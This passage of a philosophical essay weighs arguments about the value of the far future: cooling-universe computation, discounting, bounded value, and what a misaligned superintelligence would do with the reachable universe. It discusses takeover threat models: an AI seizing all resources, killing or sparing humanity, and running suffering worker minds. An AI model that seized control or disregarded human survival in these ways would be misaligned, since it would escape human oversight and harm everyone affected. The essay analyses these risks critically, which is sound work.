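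Slower minds might get more experience out of each joule. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman explain a rule that Freeman Dyson proposed for comparing fast and slow creatures. Suppose someone copies a living thing exactly, but scales down all its internal energies and the temperature of its surroundings by the same factor. Dyson assumed that the copy would have the same experiences, but more slowly. Under this rule, halving the temperature halves the speed of experience but cuts the power needed to a quarter, so each joule supports twice as much experience.

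A human body runs at about 300 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and Krauss and Starkman put its heat output at about 200 watts. By Dyson's rule, a copy at 3 kelvin would live a hundred times as slowly on 0.02 watts. It would take 8,000 calendar years to live 80 subjective years, but would use only a hundredth of the energy a human body uses in 80 years. The rule assumes that consciousness depends on a creature's structure rather than its material, and nobody knows how to build such a copy. The rule also applies only to copies of a single design. Speeding up a person a billion times by raising their temperature would make them far hotter than the centre of the Sun, so fast minds would need a different design.

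### What waiting might gain

For minds that run on computers, the usual starting point is Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. Erasure turns two possible states of a memory into one. The disorder, or entropy, that leaves the memory has to go somewhere else, and a colder place needs less heat to absorb the same amount of it. The limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and about a hundred times less at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

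A reversible computer can avoid erasing its intermediate results by keeping them all and then retracing its steps, which in principle uses up no energy. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and reuse its memory, so the limit still applies to a mind that runs for long enough.

Sandberg and colleagues propose that some civilisations may be dormant until the universe cools, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The temperature of the background radiation halves each time distances in the universe double. After about a hundred doublings, some 1.4 trillion years from now by their estimate, it will have dropped below that of a fainter radiation from the cosmic horizon, which stays at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it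 can today. At that rate, the mass-energy of the Earth would support more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would if it were used now.

This would supply the physical premise for the exhaustion argument. If the number of good lives increased in proportion to erasures, a civilisation that used everything today would get one life for every 10³⁰ it could have had by waiting. Its future could still contain 10²⁴ good lives, a great deal of value by any ordinary standard, but it would have lost almost all the value it could have had.

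Anyone who wants to get much done can't achieve the full gain, though, because a computer heats itself as it works and can stay very cold only by working slowly. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the number of erasures from a fixed stock of energy grows only with the fourth root of the time taken, so taking 10,000 times as long yields ten times as many. The table applies their assumptions to a civilisation that burns all the ordinary matter of a supercluster.

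| How the civilisation uses the energy | Working temperature (kelvin) | Bits erased | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's background temperature | 2.7 | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | none |
| Evenly over 10³³ years | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 times |
| Evenly over 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million times |
| As slowly as the final temperature allows | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ times |

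The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the second row, but its stated power, duration and temperature for that case lead to about 10⁹⁰. Sandberg and colleagues consider the third row more realistic than the last, which would involve pausing for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Even the third row requires protons to last much longer than 10³⁴ years, and physicists don't know whether they will.

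The gain also applies only to value that comes from computation. A biological person needs as much food in a cold universe as in a warm one, so a life that takes 10¹³ joules now would take about the same amount in a trillion years.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Even for computers, using resources early might not lose anything. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that Sandberg and colleagues overlooked most of the places where entropy can go. The aestivation paper assumes that a computer has to send its waste entropy into the background radiation. Today's universe is full of other systems that are out of equilibrium with each other and could absorb that entropy, in which case the temperature of the background radiation doesn't matter.

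An ideal engine can run on the heat flowing between two blocks of metal, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100, use the work to erase bits, and put the entropy into the colder block. If each block needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, the engine can erase about 5 × 10²⁵ bits by the time both reach 250 kelvin. It would erase the same number if the owner first insulated the blocks and waited a trillion years. Erasing bits uses up the blocks' negentropy, the gap between their present disorder and the most they could have, and each bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any date.

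Waiting helps only when no such differences remain. Suppose both blocks, and everything else the civilisation owns, have reached 300 kelvin, so the only difference left to exploit is between its possessions and the sky. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, the civilisation could erase about a thousand times as many bits by waiting for the sky to cool from 3 kelvin to 0.003. Even then, it could instead trap some of the background radiation in a large insulated box and use the box as another cold block. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation would have a reason to wait only after it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within that matter.

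Bennett and colleagues caution that a civilisation that lets its waste heat escape into the sky today "eats the seed corn", because it can't recover that heat to use when the sky is colder. The fast civilisation in the example would do this, since it would have no other practical way to get rid of so much heat in 1,000 years. If it runs on sunlight, however, it loses something only compared with an owner patient enough to take the Sun apart. Bennett and colleagues also doubt that waiting would still bring a gain in a more realistic model of the universe, in which insulation is imperfect and radiation thins out as space expands.

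Hurrying can also waste energy through a kind of friction. In the computers that Bennett and colleagues consider most realistic, the energy lost to this friction per step doubles if each step takes half as long. Working too slowly is wasteful too, because errors build up and need correcting. If energy is the scarce resource, the best speed lies between these extremes. Running ten times faster than the best speed would create about five times as much entropy per step, and running a million times faster would create 500,000 times as much.

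A civilisation could finish early without this waste by building more computers and running each one at the best speed, instead of making any single mind go fast. Using resources early is therefore not wasteful in itself, although running minds too fast is, and so is throwing away heat that someone could have kept.

### No civilisation can avoid running out

Dyson hoped that a civilisation could live forever on a finite stock of energy. It would gradually cool down, think more slowly, and hibernate for an increasing share of the time to get rid of its heat. Suppose its working temperature falls in proportion to *t*⁻⁰·⁴, where *t* is the age of the universe. By the formulas that Krauss and Starkman set out, its total subjective time would double each time the universe became 32 times as old, and the energy it needed for the rest of its future would halve. The energy would therefore never run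 out, and the civilisation's subjective time would grow without limit.

Krauss and Starkman argue that hibernation can't make a finite stock of energy last through endless experience. In a universe with constant dark energy, radiation from the horizon sets a minimum temperature. Keeping anything colder than that takes more free energy than it saves, so each moment of experience requires some minimum amount of energy, and a finite stock can support only a finite number of moments. Hibernation also needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it.

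Krauss and Starkman think the problem is more general than dark energy. They argue that a civilisation in any expanding universe could gather only a finite amount of energy, because gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region and background radiation thins out too fast for a collector to keep up. A finite system also has finite memory, so it has to keep erasing data or go over the same data forever. Beings with metabolisms like ours could still last more than 10⁵⁰ years. Krauss and Starkman allow for speculative escapes, such as moving into newly created universes, and their conclusion about conscious life assumes that consciousness has a physical, computational basis.

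If they are right, even the most patient civilisation will be followed by endless emptiness. This is a problem for the exhaustion argument, because a thousand years and a trillion years are both a negligible share of an endless future. If a long empty period were enough to make a future nearly worthless, every possible future, including the best one, would be nearly worthless. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of the argument has to explain why timing or duration matters in itself.

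### Discounting the future

Economists usually discount later benefits, and some people would do the same for later lives, which favours using resources early. If a life is worth 1 percent less for each year it lies in the future, the fast civilisation's 10²⁴ lives are worth as much as 10²³ lives today. The slow civilisation's are worth about 10¹⁴, a billionth as much.

Discounting also makes the later ages unimportant. At the same rate, less than 0.005 percent of the slow civilisation's value comes after year 1,000, although nearly all of its people live after that. Someone who discounts like this can agree that the distant future has little value, but that follows from the discounting, whether or not resources run out. Exhaustion would support the same conclusion only if later lives counted for more than earlier ones, which is the reverse of discounting.

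Sandberg and colleagues give several reasons why an advanced civilisation might discount the future very little. People often discount later benefits because they might not live to collect them, which is less of a concern for a civilisation that has made itself safe. Sandberg and colleagues also follow the philosopher John Broome in distinguishing goods that people buy from well-being. It can make sense to discount the price of next century's wheat while valuing next century's happiness as much as today's.

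They add that a civilisation could pause its minds while it waits. If it discounts only for the time its members experience, a trillion years of hibernation would count as an instant. This makes it easier to justify saving resources for a larger reward later, but it doesn't make early use any worse if the later reward is the same size.

### Diminishing value and large worlds

Many people doubt that a trillion trillion lives are a trillion times as good as a trillion lives. On a bounded view, each additional life adds less than the one before, and the total value never exceeds some limit. Suppose the value of *n* good lives is *n*/(*n* + 10¹²), so the limit is 1. The value of 10²⁴ lives is then within one part in a trillion of that limit. The fast and slow civilisations are still equally valuable, since they contain the same number of lives. A bounded view also weakens the physical case for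 waiting, because 10³⁰ times as many lives would add almost no value.

The exhaustion argument does succeed if the value of extra lives diminishes separately within each period. Suppose a century is worth the square root of the number of good lives in it. The fast civilisation has 10²³ lives in each of its 10 centuries, which gives a total value of about 3 × 10¹². The slow civilisation has only 10¹⁴ lives in each century, but it lasts 10 billion centuries, so its total value is 10¹⁷, over 30,000 times more.

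This view is hard to defend, however. It implies that moving half of a century's people to an empty century would make the world better, even if every life went exactly as before. It also needs a rule for whose centuries count. For minds that run a billion times as fast as ours, 1,000 calendar years contain 10 billion subjective centuries. If those count, the difference between the civilisations disappears.

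A defender may get little help from views that reject additive value, such as average utilitarianism. On that view, a world is as good as the average well-being of everyone in it, so adding people matters only if it changes the average. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that many of these views behave like additive ones if there is a large enough "background population" of people or animals whom our choices don't affect.

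The mathematics is simple for averages. If *n* new lives with average well-being *w* join *N* existing lives with average well-being *c*, the overall average changes by

*n*(*w* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is very close to *n*(*w* − *c*)/*N*, so adding twice as many people has almost twice the effect, as on an additive view.

Tarsney and Thomas start from an example with 10 billion people, all at well-being level 1. Someone can either raise them all to level 2 or add new people at level 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, improving the existing people's lives always gives the higher average, however many new people could be added. Now suppose there were also 10 trillion past animals with an average well-being of 0. Improving the existing people's lives gives an overall average of about 0.002, while adding 100 billion new people gives about 0.016, so the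 larger population is now much better by this measure.

The real background population is probably much larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. In an earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) compare preventing a catastrophe that would keep 10¹⁷ future people from existing with raising 10 billion present people from welfare level 1 to 1.5. They assume the future people would be at level 2 and the background population is at 0. With no background population, average utilitarianism makes preventing the catastrophe about twice as valuable as raising present welfare. The ratio rises to 4,000 with a background population of 10¹³ and to 40 million with one of 10²⁰, which is almost exactly the ratio an additive view gives.

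The same reasoning applies to bounded views in which extra people add less and less value, and to many views that give weight to equality. One exception is geometric rank-discounting, which gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the next person down in well-being. On this view, adding one excellent life just below the best existing ones in a large enough world could do so much harm that no number of even better lives would make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and find it crazy.

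Someone might avoid these results by ignoring everyone we can't affect, including people in the past. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. They also describe two people who have the same theory and perfect information but live at different times. Because of that difference, their choices leave both worse off by that theory than another available outcome would.

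All the views Tarsney and Thomas consider rank worlds only by how many lives there are at each level of well-being, not by when they are lived. This matters most for the exhaustion argument because it makes the fast and slow civilisations equal on every view, whatever the size of the background population. The views can differ about how much would be lost if early use produced fewer lives. On the average view, with only past mammals in the background, 10²⁴ good lives would bring the overall average to within a millionth of its limit, so waiting to create more would hardly help. If the universe also contains many civilisations beyond our reach, the average view becomes nearly additive, and the extra lives would matter.

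### Variety and continuity

A long history may be valuable because it gives a civilisation time to discover more ways to live. That variety might matter, since a thousand copies of one very good life might be worth little more than the original. The fast civilisation would have plenty of variety, with 8 × 10²² people alive at once. But if generations are 25 years apart, it would have only 40 generations to build on each other's music, mathematics and customs, while the slow civilisation would have 40 billion.

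This gives the exhaustion argument some support if the people live at ordinary speed, but much less if they are fast minds, who could fit as many generations into 1,000 calendar years as ordinary people fit into a trillion. Variety is also finite. Krauss and Starkman point out that a civilisation with a limited supply of information can carry out only a limited number of different computations before it has to repeat itself. On a view that values variety, the repetitions would add little, however long they continued.

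Continuity may matter apart from variety. Someone could think it good that there are always people somewhere, carrying on what others began, and bad if this ends when it could have continued. On this view, the fast civilisation is much worse than the slow one, even though it has as many people. The exhaustion argument then succeeds against a civilisation that uses up all its resources.

Continuity needs very little energy, though. At 4 kilowatts each, 10 billion people could live for a trillion years on about one part in 8,000 of the fast civilisation's stock. The civilisation could spend the rest in its first 1,000 years and still sustain a population larger than today's for that long. So valuing continuity gives a reason to preserve the last small share of the resources, but almost no reason to avoid spending most of them early.

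### Fairness to those who come later

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a community that must choose whether to conserve or deplete its resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for a few centuries, and then much worse for many centuries. Depletion seems clearly wrong. But the choice also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries nobody is alive who would have existed under conservation. If the later people's lives are worth living, depletion is not worse for any of them, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit concluded that depletion is just as objectionable as if the same people existed either way.

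Depletion, in his case, reduces the quality of life of many later people by much more than it benefits the earlier ones, so it is bad on an additive view too. The fast civilisation, by contrast, reduces nobody's quality of life, because it has no descendants by the time its resources run out.

Fairness can still matter when the total is the same. Suppose a stock of energy can give 1,000 people lives at level 10. The owners could instead give the first 500 people lives at level 15, which leaves the last 500 at level 5. The total is 10,000 either way, but anyone who cares about equality will think the uneven future is worse. Fairness therefore supports the exhaustion argument when early spending leaves later people poor, but not when it means that later people never exist.

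Early use would have clear victims if the later people already existed. For example, a billion people might store enough energy for the rest of their lives and hibernate until the universe is colder, as in the aestivation hypothesis. While they sleep, another group uses up that energy to live good lives. Total wellbeing might be just as high, but the sleepers have lost lives they were counting on, and Parfit's non-identity problem doesn't arise. They could object to the theft just as strongly if the thieves made the energy last a trillion years.

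## What the resources are worth in the hands of a misaligned superintelligence

In the misuse argument, a superintelligence with arbitrary goals takes the reachable universe and fills it with things that benefit nobody, so the whole future has little value, however long the energy lasts. By contrast, thieves who used stolen energy to live good lives would still get some value from it.

### Why a machine might have no use for consciousness

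Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, on the principle that a feature of minds will exist in the far future mainly if something wants it to. They imagine a region of the sky ten thousand years from now, ten thousand light years in radius, where a shell around every star collects energy that makes nobody happy. This outcome follows from the principle only if consciousness is not the most efficient way to think and the machine does not want consciousness for its own sake.

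*Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page of the supplement, defends the first of these claims by separating what a thought does from how it feels to think it. The computer Deep Blue beat the best human chess players, presumably without feeling anything. The right nerve signals could make a body with no brain go through the motions of a sneeze, but nobody would feel it. Even if feelings help people reflect on their own reasoning, a machine might do the same job differently, just as fireflies make light with their own enzymes while anglerfish use glowing bacteria.

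Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is AIXI, an equation that describes an ideal reasoner. AIXI could solve an enormous range of problems, and no step in it looks like experience. But it needs infinite computing power, so it is weak evidence about the most efficient way to think with a finite amount. They also concede in a note that the hypotheses AIXI considers are large enough to contain universes, perhaps with conscious observers.

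A machine that started out conscious might not stay that way. It could redesign itself, and it would keep its feelings only if they served its goals or it valued them for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares, using figures they describe as made up, put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower.

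On an additive view, even a small chance of the better outcome matters a great deal. If there is a 10 percent chance that the machine would create as many good lives as people would, the expected value is a tenth of the best possible, the same as if people were certain to get 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect an empty future, but their reasons don't establish the near-certainty that step 5 requires.

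### Good lives as a by-product

If a superintelligence killed everyone, its own civilisation would remain on Earth, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave none. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a takeover therefore need not destroy all future moral value. How much value remained would depend on whether anyone in that civilisation had a life worth living.

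*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or otherwise have interests of their own. People may never agree on this. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*, an issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, describes a paper in which Adam Bales and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind discuss ways society could decide how to treat AI systems while people still disagree.

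Yudkowsky and Soares explain how AI systems might become conscious by accident. Companies train the systems to predict what humans write, which probably leads them to imitate some of what goes on in human minds. A system might model a person in such detail that the model was briefly conscious, or it might reuse its machinery for modelling feelings for other purposes. They think it is possible, but quite unlikely, that conscious machines would kill everyone and then build a magnificent civilisation.

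*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who expect very little value from unaligned AIs often picture a paperclip maximiser. The post bases this partly on a Twitter poll, which can show what people picture but not what an actual system would do.

The amount of accidental good could be large in absolute terms. If a superintelligence used a thousandth of its resources on conscious workers who happened to enjoy their lives, and the rest on unconscious machinery, the good part would be worth 20 million galaxies. A civilisation run by people might not do vastly better. If it used 1 percent of its resources to create good lives and the rest on luxuries that made nobody happier, its future would be only ten times as valuable.

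A critic in the comments on the post expects people to do better than that, arguing that most beings in the far future would exist for reasons other than economic production and that people who thought hard about what to do with astronomical wealth would become more altruistic. The critic still doesn't think these points make a clear and strong case that misaligned AI would be worth less. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some humans are sociopaths or sadists. A future under human control could fall far short of the best one.

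### Successors that people might welcome

Some people would not mind if machines replaced us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, has called it arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, along with a newspaper report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans over digital life.

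The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* presents an argument for this attitude. He assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty. He then defends the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make future lives much better whenever we can do so without giving up much ourselves, even if this changes which individuals will exist.

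Shiller starts from the common view that it is wrong to enrich ourselves when this harms future generations far more than it benefits us. He gives global warming as an example. As in Parfit's case of depletion, the wrong can't be that particular people end up worse off, so it must be that we chose a future with less well-being. If it is wrong to choose such a future for a small gain, Shiller finds it hard to see why we would have no reason to choose a future with more well-being when we would lose little by doing so.

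Energy, land and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures might use them to live much better lives than ours. Shiller therefore concludes that once we can build such creatures, we should let the human species end and leave the resources to them. He has in mind a gradual decline over generations and rejects forcing it on anyone. He doesn't claim that it would be wrong for us to refuse.

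One objection is that imperfection gives human lives depth. Shiller replies that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of imperfection, and that designers could give their creations whatever obstacles make a life better. Improving human beings instead would not be simpler, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and would still need food and space. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do, and that a token number of humans could survive in small communities.

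The successors in Shiller's argument would live well because their designers would choose their traits. The argument suggests that the resources could be just as valuable in the hands of nonhuman beings, but it gives no reason to expect this of a misaligned superintelligence, which nobody designed to live well.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes an essay in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks which misaligned systems we should be happy to leave the universe to. He calls a system a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and the aligned future is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

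Christiano separates whether an AI deserves our sympathy from whether it would be good if the AI got what it wants. A machine might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, but still want to fill the galaxies with junk. Its wants matter more for the long run because they determine what happens to everything else. He thinks people who expect the best from AI are comparing it to the children they raise. He finds it just as realistic that an automated PepsiCo would spread through space, maximising something like profit. He also worries that companies will build machines that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy, whether or not they deserve it.

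He still thinks some misaligned systems would be good successors, and gives an example that he admits is crazy. In it, we simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over to them. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its home and gain another, which seems better than all of them running a 10 percent risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could keep their own planets and take a second one. To stop them, we could test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others, and hand over control only if they would.

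Christiano would still much rather build an aligned AI, because people could then take their time deciding what they want. But if he had to guess, he says, misaligned systems pursuing their own goals might recover 25 percent of the expected value that we would lose by building them. He adds that more thought could move the figure to zero or to more than 90 percent. At 25 percent, misuse of the resources would destroy three-quarters of the future's value, which is an enormous loss but leaves the equivalent of 5 billion galaxies. His example gives that guess only limited support, because in it someone chooses the successors and tests them first. A system that escaped from an AI company would not have been chosen and tested in this way.

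Yudkowsky and Soares also want a future with many kinds of minds in it, including some very unlike ours. They argue that this is a reason not to give control to an arbitrary superintelligence, because most possible minds would not share that wish and would leave no room for others. They also do not think it would be enough for the machine's goals to be complicated. In a parable by Soares, a superintelligence fills galaxies with puppet shows that are all different but have no audience.

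### Goals that partly resemble ours

A system that has learned from human writing might share some of our values, but if it shared only one, the result could be strange. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as possible forever. They call this an incomprehensible tragedy compared with what could have existed, though a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the only good, should call it a triumph. The 4 kilowatts assumed earlier for each person would run 4,000 of these brains if each used one watt. Anyone who values variety, friendship or knowledge as well as pleasure would consider nearly all of that energy wasted.

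A machine might instead have many goals, with good lives among them. It is natural to assume that it would then give good lives a share of the resources in proportion to how much it cared. That depends on the shape of its preferences. Suppose it puts a weight of *w* on good lives and 1 − *w* on paperclips, and devotes a share *x* of its resources to good lives. If its satisfaction with each goal grows in a straight line, it maximises

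*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)

and for any *w* below one half, the best choice is *x* = 0. It cares about good lives and creates none, because every unit of resources does more for paperclips. If each goal has diminishing returns that follow a logarithm, it maximises

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

and the best choice is *x* = *w*. A machine that gave good lives one hundredth of the weight would then leave them 200 million galaxies.

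A superintelligence whose preferences partly resembled human values could preserve a great deal of value or none. Nobody knows what kind of preferences training would produce, or whether they would survive as the system redesigned itself.

### Outcomes worse than an empty universe

If minds could have good lives as a by-product of a superintelligence's plans, they could also have terrible ones. Researchers call the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk. A commenter on Christiano's essay argues that pain probably evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, and its presence in many kinds of animals suggests that it may be the simplest way to do that. A superintelligence that built huge numbers of worker minds might give them pain for the same reason, even if it were indifferent to their suffering rather than cruel. Humans evolved to feel for one another partly because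 they had to live together, which a machine with no equals would not need to do.

The supplement's reasons for expecting an empty universe count against this. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is clear that the most efficient way to make decisions would not rely on pleasure and pain. If they are right, neither suffering nor happy workers are likely. The commenter adds that the amount of suffering depends largely on what a program needs in order to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, a careless machine would create many that do, but if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, there may be few.

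The LessWrong essay on permanent disempowerment notes that farm animals suffer as a side effect of how people use them, and it predicts that humans would escape this fate because a mature superintelligence would have no use for them. The workers it built for itself would be at risk of similar suffering, since it would use them much as people use farm animals.

Even a small share of the resources could make the whole future bad. Suppose people live happily in 20 galaxies, a billionth of the total, while the superintelligence uses a thousandth of its resources, about 20 million galaxies, on minds that suffer. If suffering is as bad as an equal amount of happiness is good, the suffering outweighs the happiness by a million to one.

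This changes the sign of the argument, because an empty universe would now be the better outcome. Let the best human future be worth 1 and the future with suffering be worth −*s*, and suppose these are the only possibilities if humanity survives, with a chance *p* of the good one. Survival then improves the far future only if *p* − (1 − *p*)*s* is more than zero, which means

*p* > *s*/(1 + *s*)

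If the alternative is an empty future, *s* is 0 and any chance of a good future is enough. If a thousandth of the resources go to suffering, *s* is about 0.001 and the chance has to be above 0.1 percent. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, *s* is 1 and the chance has to be above 50 percent. People who think suffering matters more than happiness would set *s* higher.

Waste can also be a good thing in this case, because starlight that escapes into space, or fuel that rivals burn in a race, cannot be used to sustain minds in pain. Exhausting resources early would be better if it reduced total suffering, but a machine that ran all its unhappy workers in the first thousand years would cause as much suffering as one that spread them over a trillion.

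Preventing this outcome would matter more than preventing an empty future. Moving 1 percent of probability from the bad future to the good one is worth 0.01 × (1 + *s*). The formula leaves out everyone alive today, who have strong reasons to survive regardless of what happens in other galaxies.

Keeping a superintelligence under human control might not avoid the problem either. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. People who kept their machines obedient by mistreating them could also spread suffering across the galaxies.

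### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the size of the universe is no reason to expect a misaligned superintelligence to leave people alone. To spare the Earth, a machine that had built a shell around the Sun would have to leave a hole for the sunlight the Earth receives, which is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then $170 billion, is about $77, and the fact that he could easily give that much to a stranger doesn't mean he will.

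Some people expect humanity to trade for its sunlight. The law of comparative advantage, a theorem in economics, shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

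The theorem assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land and produce more there than it gains from trade, it would do better to seize it. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight only if they could turn it into something the superintelligence wanted more than anything it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could, and that seems right.

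A commenter on the essay about disempowerment suggests that a superintelligence might preserve humans to show aliens, or its own later versions, that it would be a trustworthy partner. This would take few resources, but it would work only if those observers cared how it had treated humans.

The Earth's survival probably depends on whether the superintelligence's goals favor sparing it, and how strongly they must favor it depends on how much energy that takes. Leaving a hole in the shell around the Sun so that light reaches the Earth would give up far more energy than human bodies need. At 100 watts each, 8 billion human bodies run on 800 billion watts, about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. As a share of Arnault's fortune, that is about three hundredths of a cent.

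A superintelligence that spared humanity may lose much more from delay than from leaving us sunlight. To keep the Earth habitable, it would have to limit how much heat it released there while it built its first factories. A commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that this would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies moving out of reach, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, or at least 16 billion stars, while leaving people the whole solar system would lose it only one. A machine that wanted the whole reachable universe would therefore have to care about us enough to give up about a sixty-billionth of what it could otherwise have.

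That is still a very low threshold. The same reply points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend much more than that on many things, including to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. With so few resources involved, even a faint preference for humans being alive or dead would decide what the machine did.

Soares answers in the post that making a superintelligence care about us even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it became more capable and reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. The two sides agree on how much of its resources a superintelligence would give up to satisfy such a preference, but disagree about how likely it is to have one. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a post that lists the main contributions, describes the dispute as unresolved.

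The essay on disempowerment is more hopeful. It argues that people would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took negligible resources and posed no risk, and that training on human material might give AI systems at least that much concern for us. The essay concedes that the argument fails without this premise. Critics in the comments find little comfort in human history, since people have driven species to extinction and destroyed other peoples when sparing them would have required some sacrifice.

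Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned systems would kill large fractions of the population but would be unlikely to cause literal extinction. It describes the subject as very speculative.

A superintelligence could also spare humanity without sparing the people alive at the time. The essay acknowledges that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and bring humanity back later from genetic data and internet archives. And a machine that cared about us might still change us. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a weaker species waits for humans to arrive and wonders whether they will let it carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. One member fears that the humans will have strong opinions about how its society should look and will change that society in ways the species would hate.

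### How much a billionth is worth

Even in the essay's best case, where people live as well as physics allows on their share of the resources, they would have permanently lost the rest. Their minds could never grow to match the largest ones, which would have far more matter to think with. After the stars burned out, people's small store of energy would limit how long they could live and how many could exist. They would also depend on the machine's goodwill for as long as they existed.

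How much of the future's value this would destroy depends on how value increases with the number of lives. The table below compares additive value with the previous section's bounded measure, on which *n* lives are worth *n*/(*n* + 10¹²). The numbers of lives come from Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios for biological people, assuming each of the 20 billion galaxies supports as many lives as the Milky Way.

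| What people keep | Good lives | Additive value, as a share of the best future | Bounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reachable galaxy | 2 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 | 1.00 |
| A billionth of the total (20 galaxies) | 2 × 10³⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 |
| The solar system | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.00 |
| The Earth, for about a million years | 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 0.99 |
| A reserve for 10,000 people, for a million years | 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.0001 |

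On the additive view, a billionth of the resources is worth almost nothing compared with the whole, although it would support vastly more people than have ever lived. On the bounded view, a billionth falls short of the best possible future by less than one part in 10²⁵, and the Earth alone would be worth 99 percent as much as all the resources. But even on the bounded view, keeping only a reserve much smaller than the Earth would lose almost all of the value.

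People might have to choose between a guaranteed billionth of the reachable universe and a gamble that would end in either extinction or control of all of it. On the additive view, they should gamble if the chance of winning is better than one in a billion, but on the bounded view, they should do so only if winning is almost certain.

The essay's author gives rough odds in the comments: 2 percent that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable resources, 20 percent that it dies out, and 1 percent for outcomes that warp its future against people's wishes. The remaining 77 percent is the chance that humanity gets only a sliver of the resources. If a "significant part" means a tenth and the sliver is a billionth, the 2 percent chance contributes more than two million times as much expected value as the 77 percent chance on the additive view. On the bounded view, the 77 percent chance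 contributes almost 40 times as much as the 2 percent chance.

The bounded figures also depend on counting from zero. If 10⁵⁰ good lives exist in parts of the universe we can never reach, and they count towards the same limit, the total is already so close to 1 that nothing people do can add much. The sliver then adds almost exactly a billionth of what the whole would have added, just as it does on the additive view. Tarsney and Thomas describe this effect for large background populations. Anyone who takes comfort in the bounded view therefore has to believe that the universe contains few other good lives, or that those lives should not count.

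## The astronomical waste argument on speed and safety

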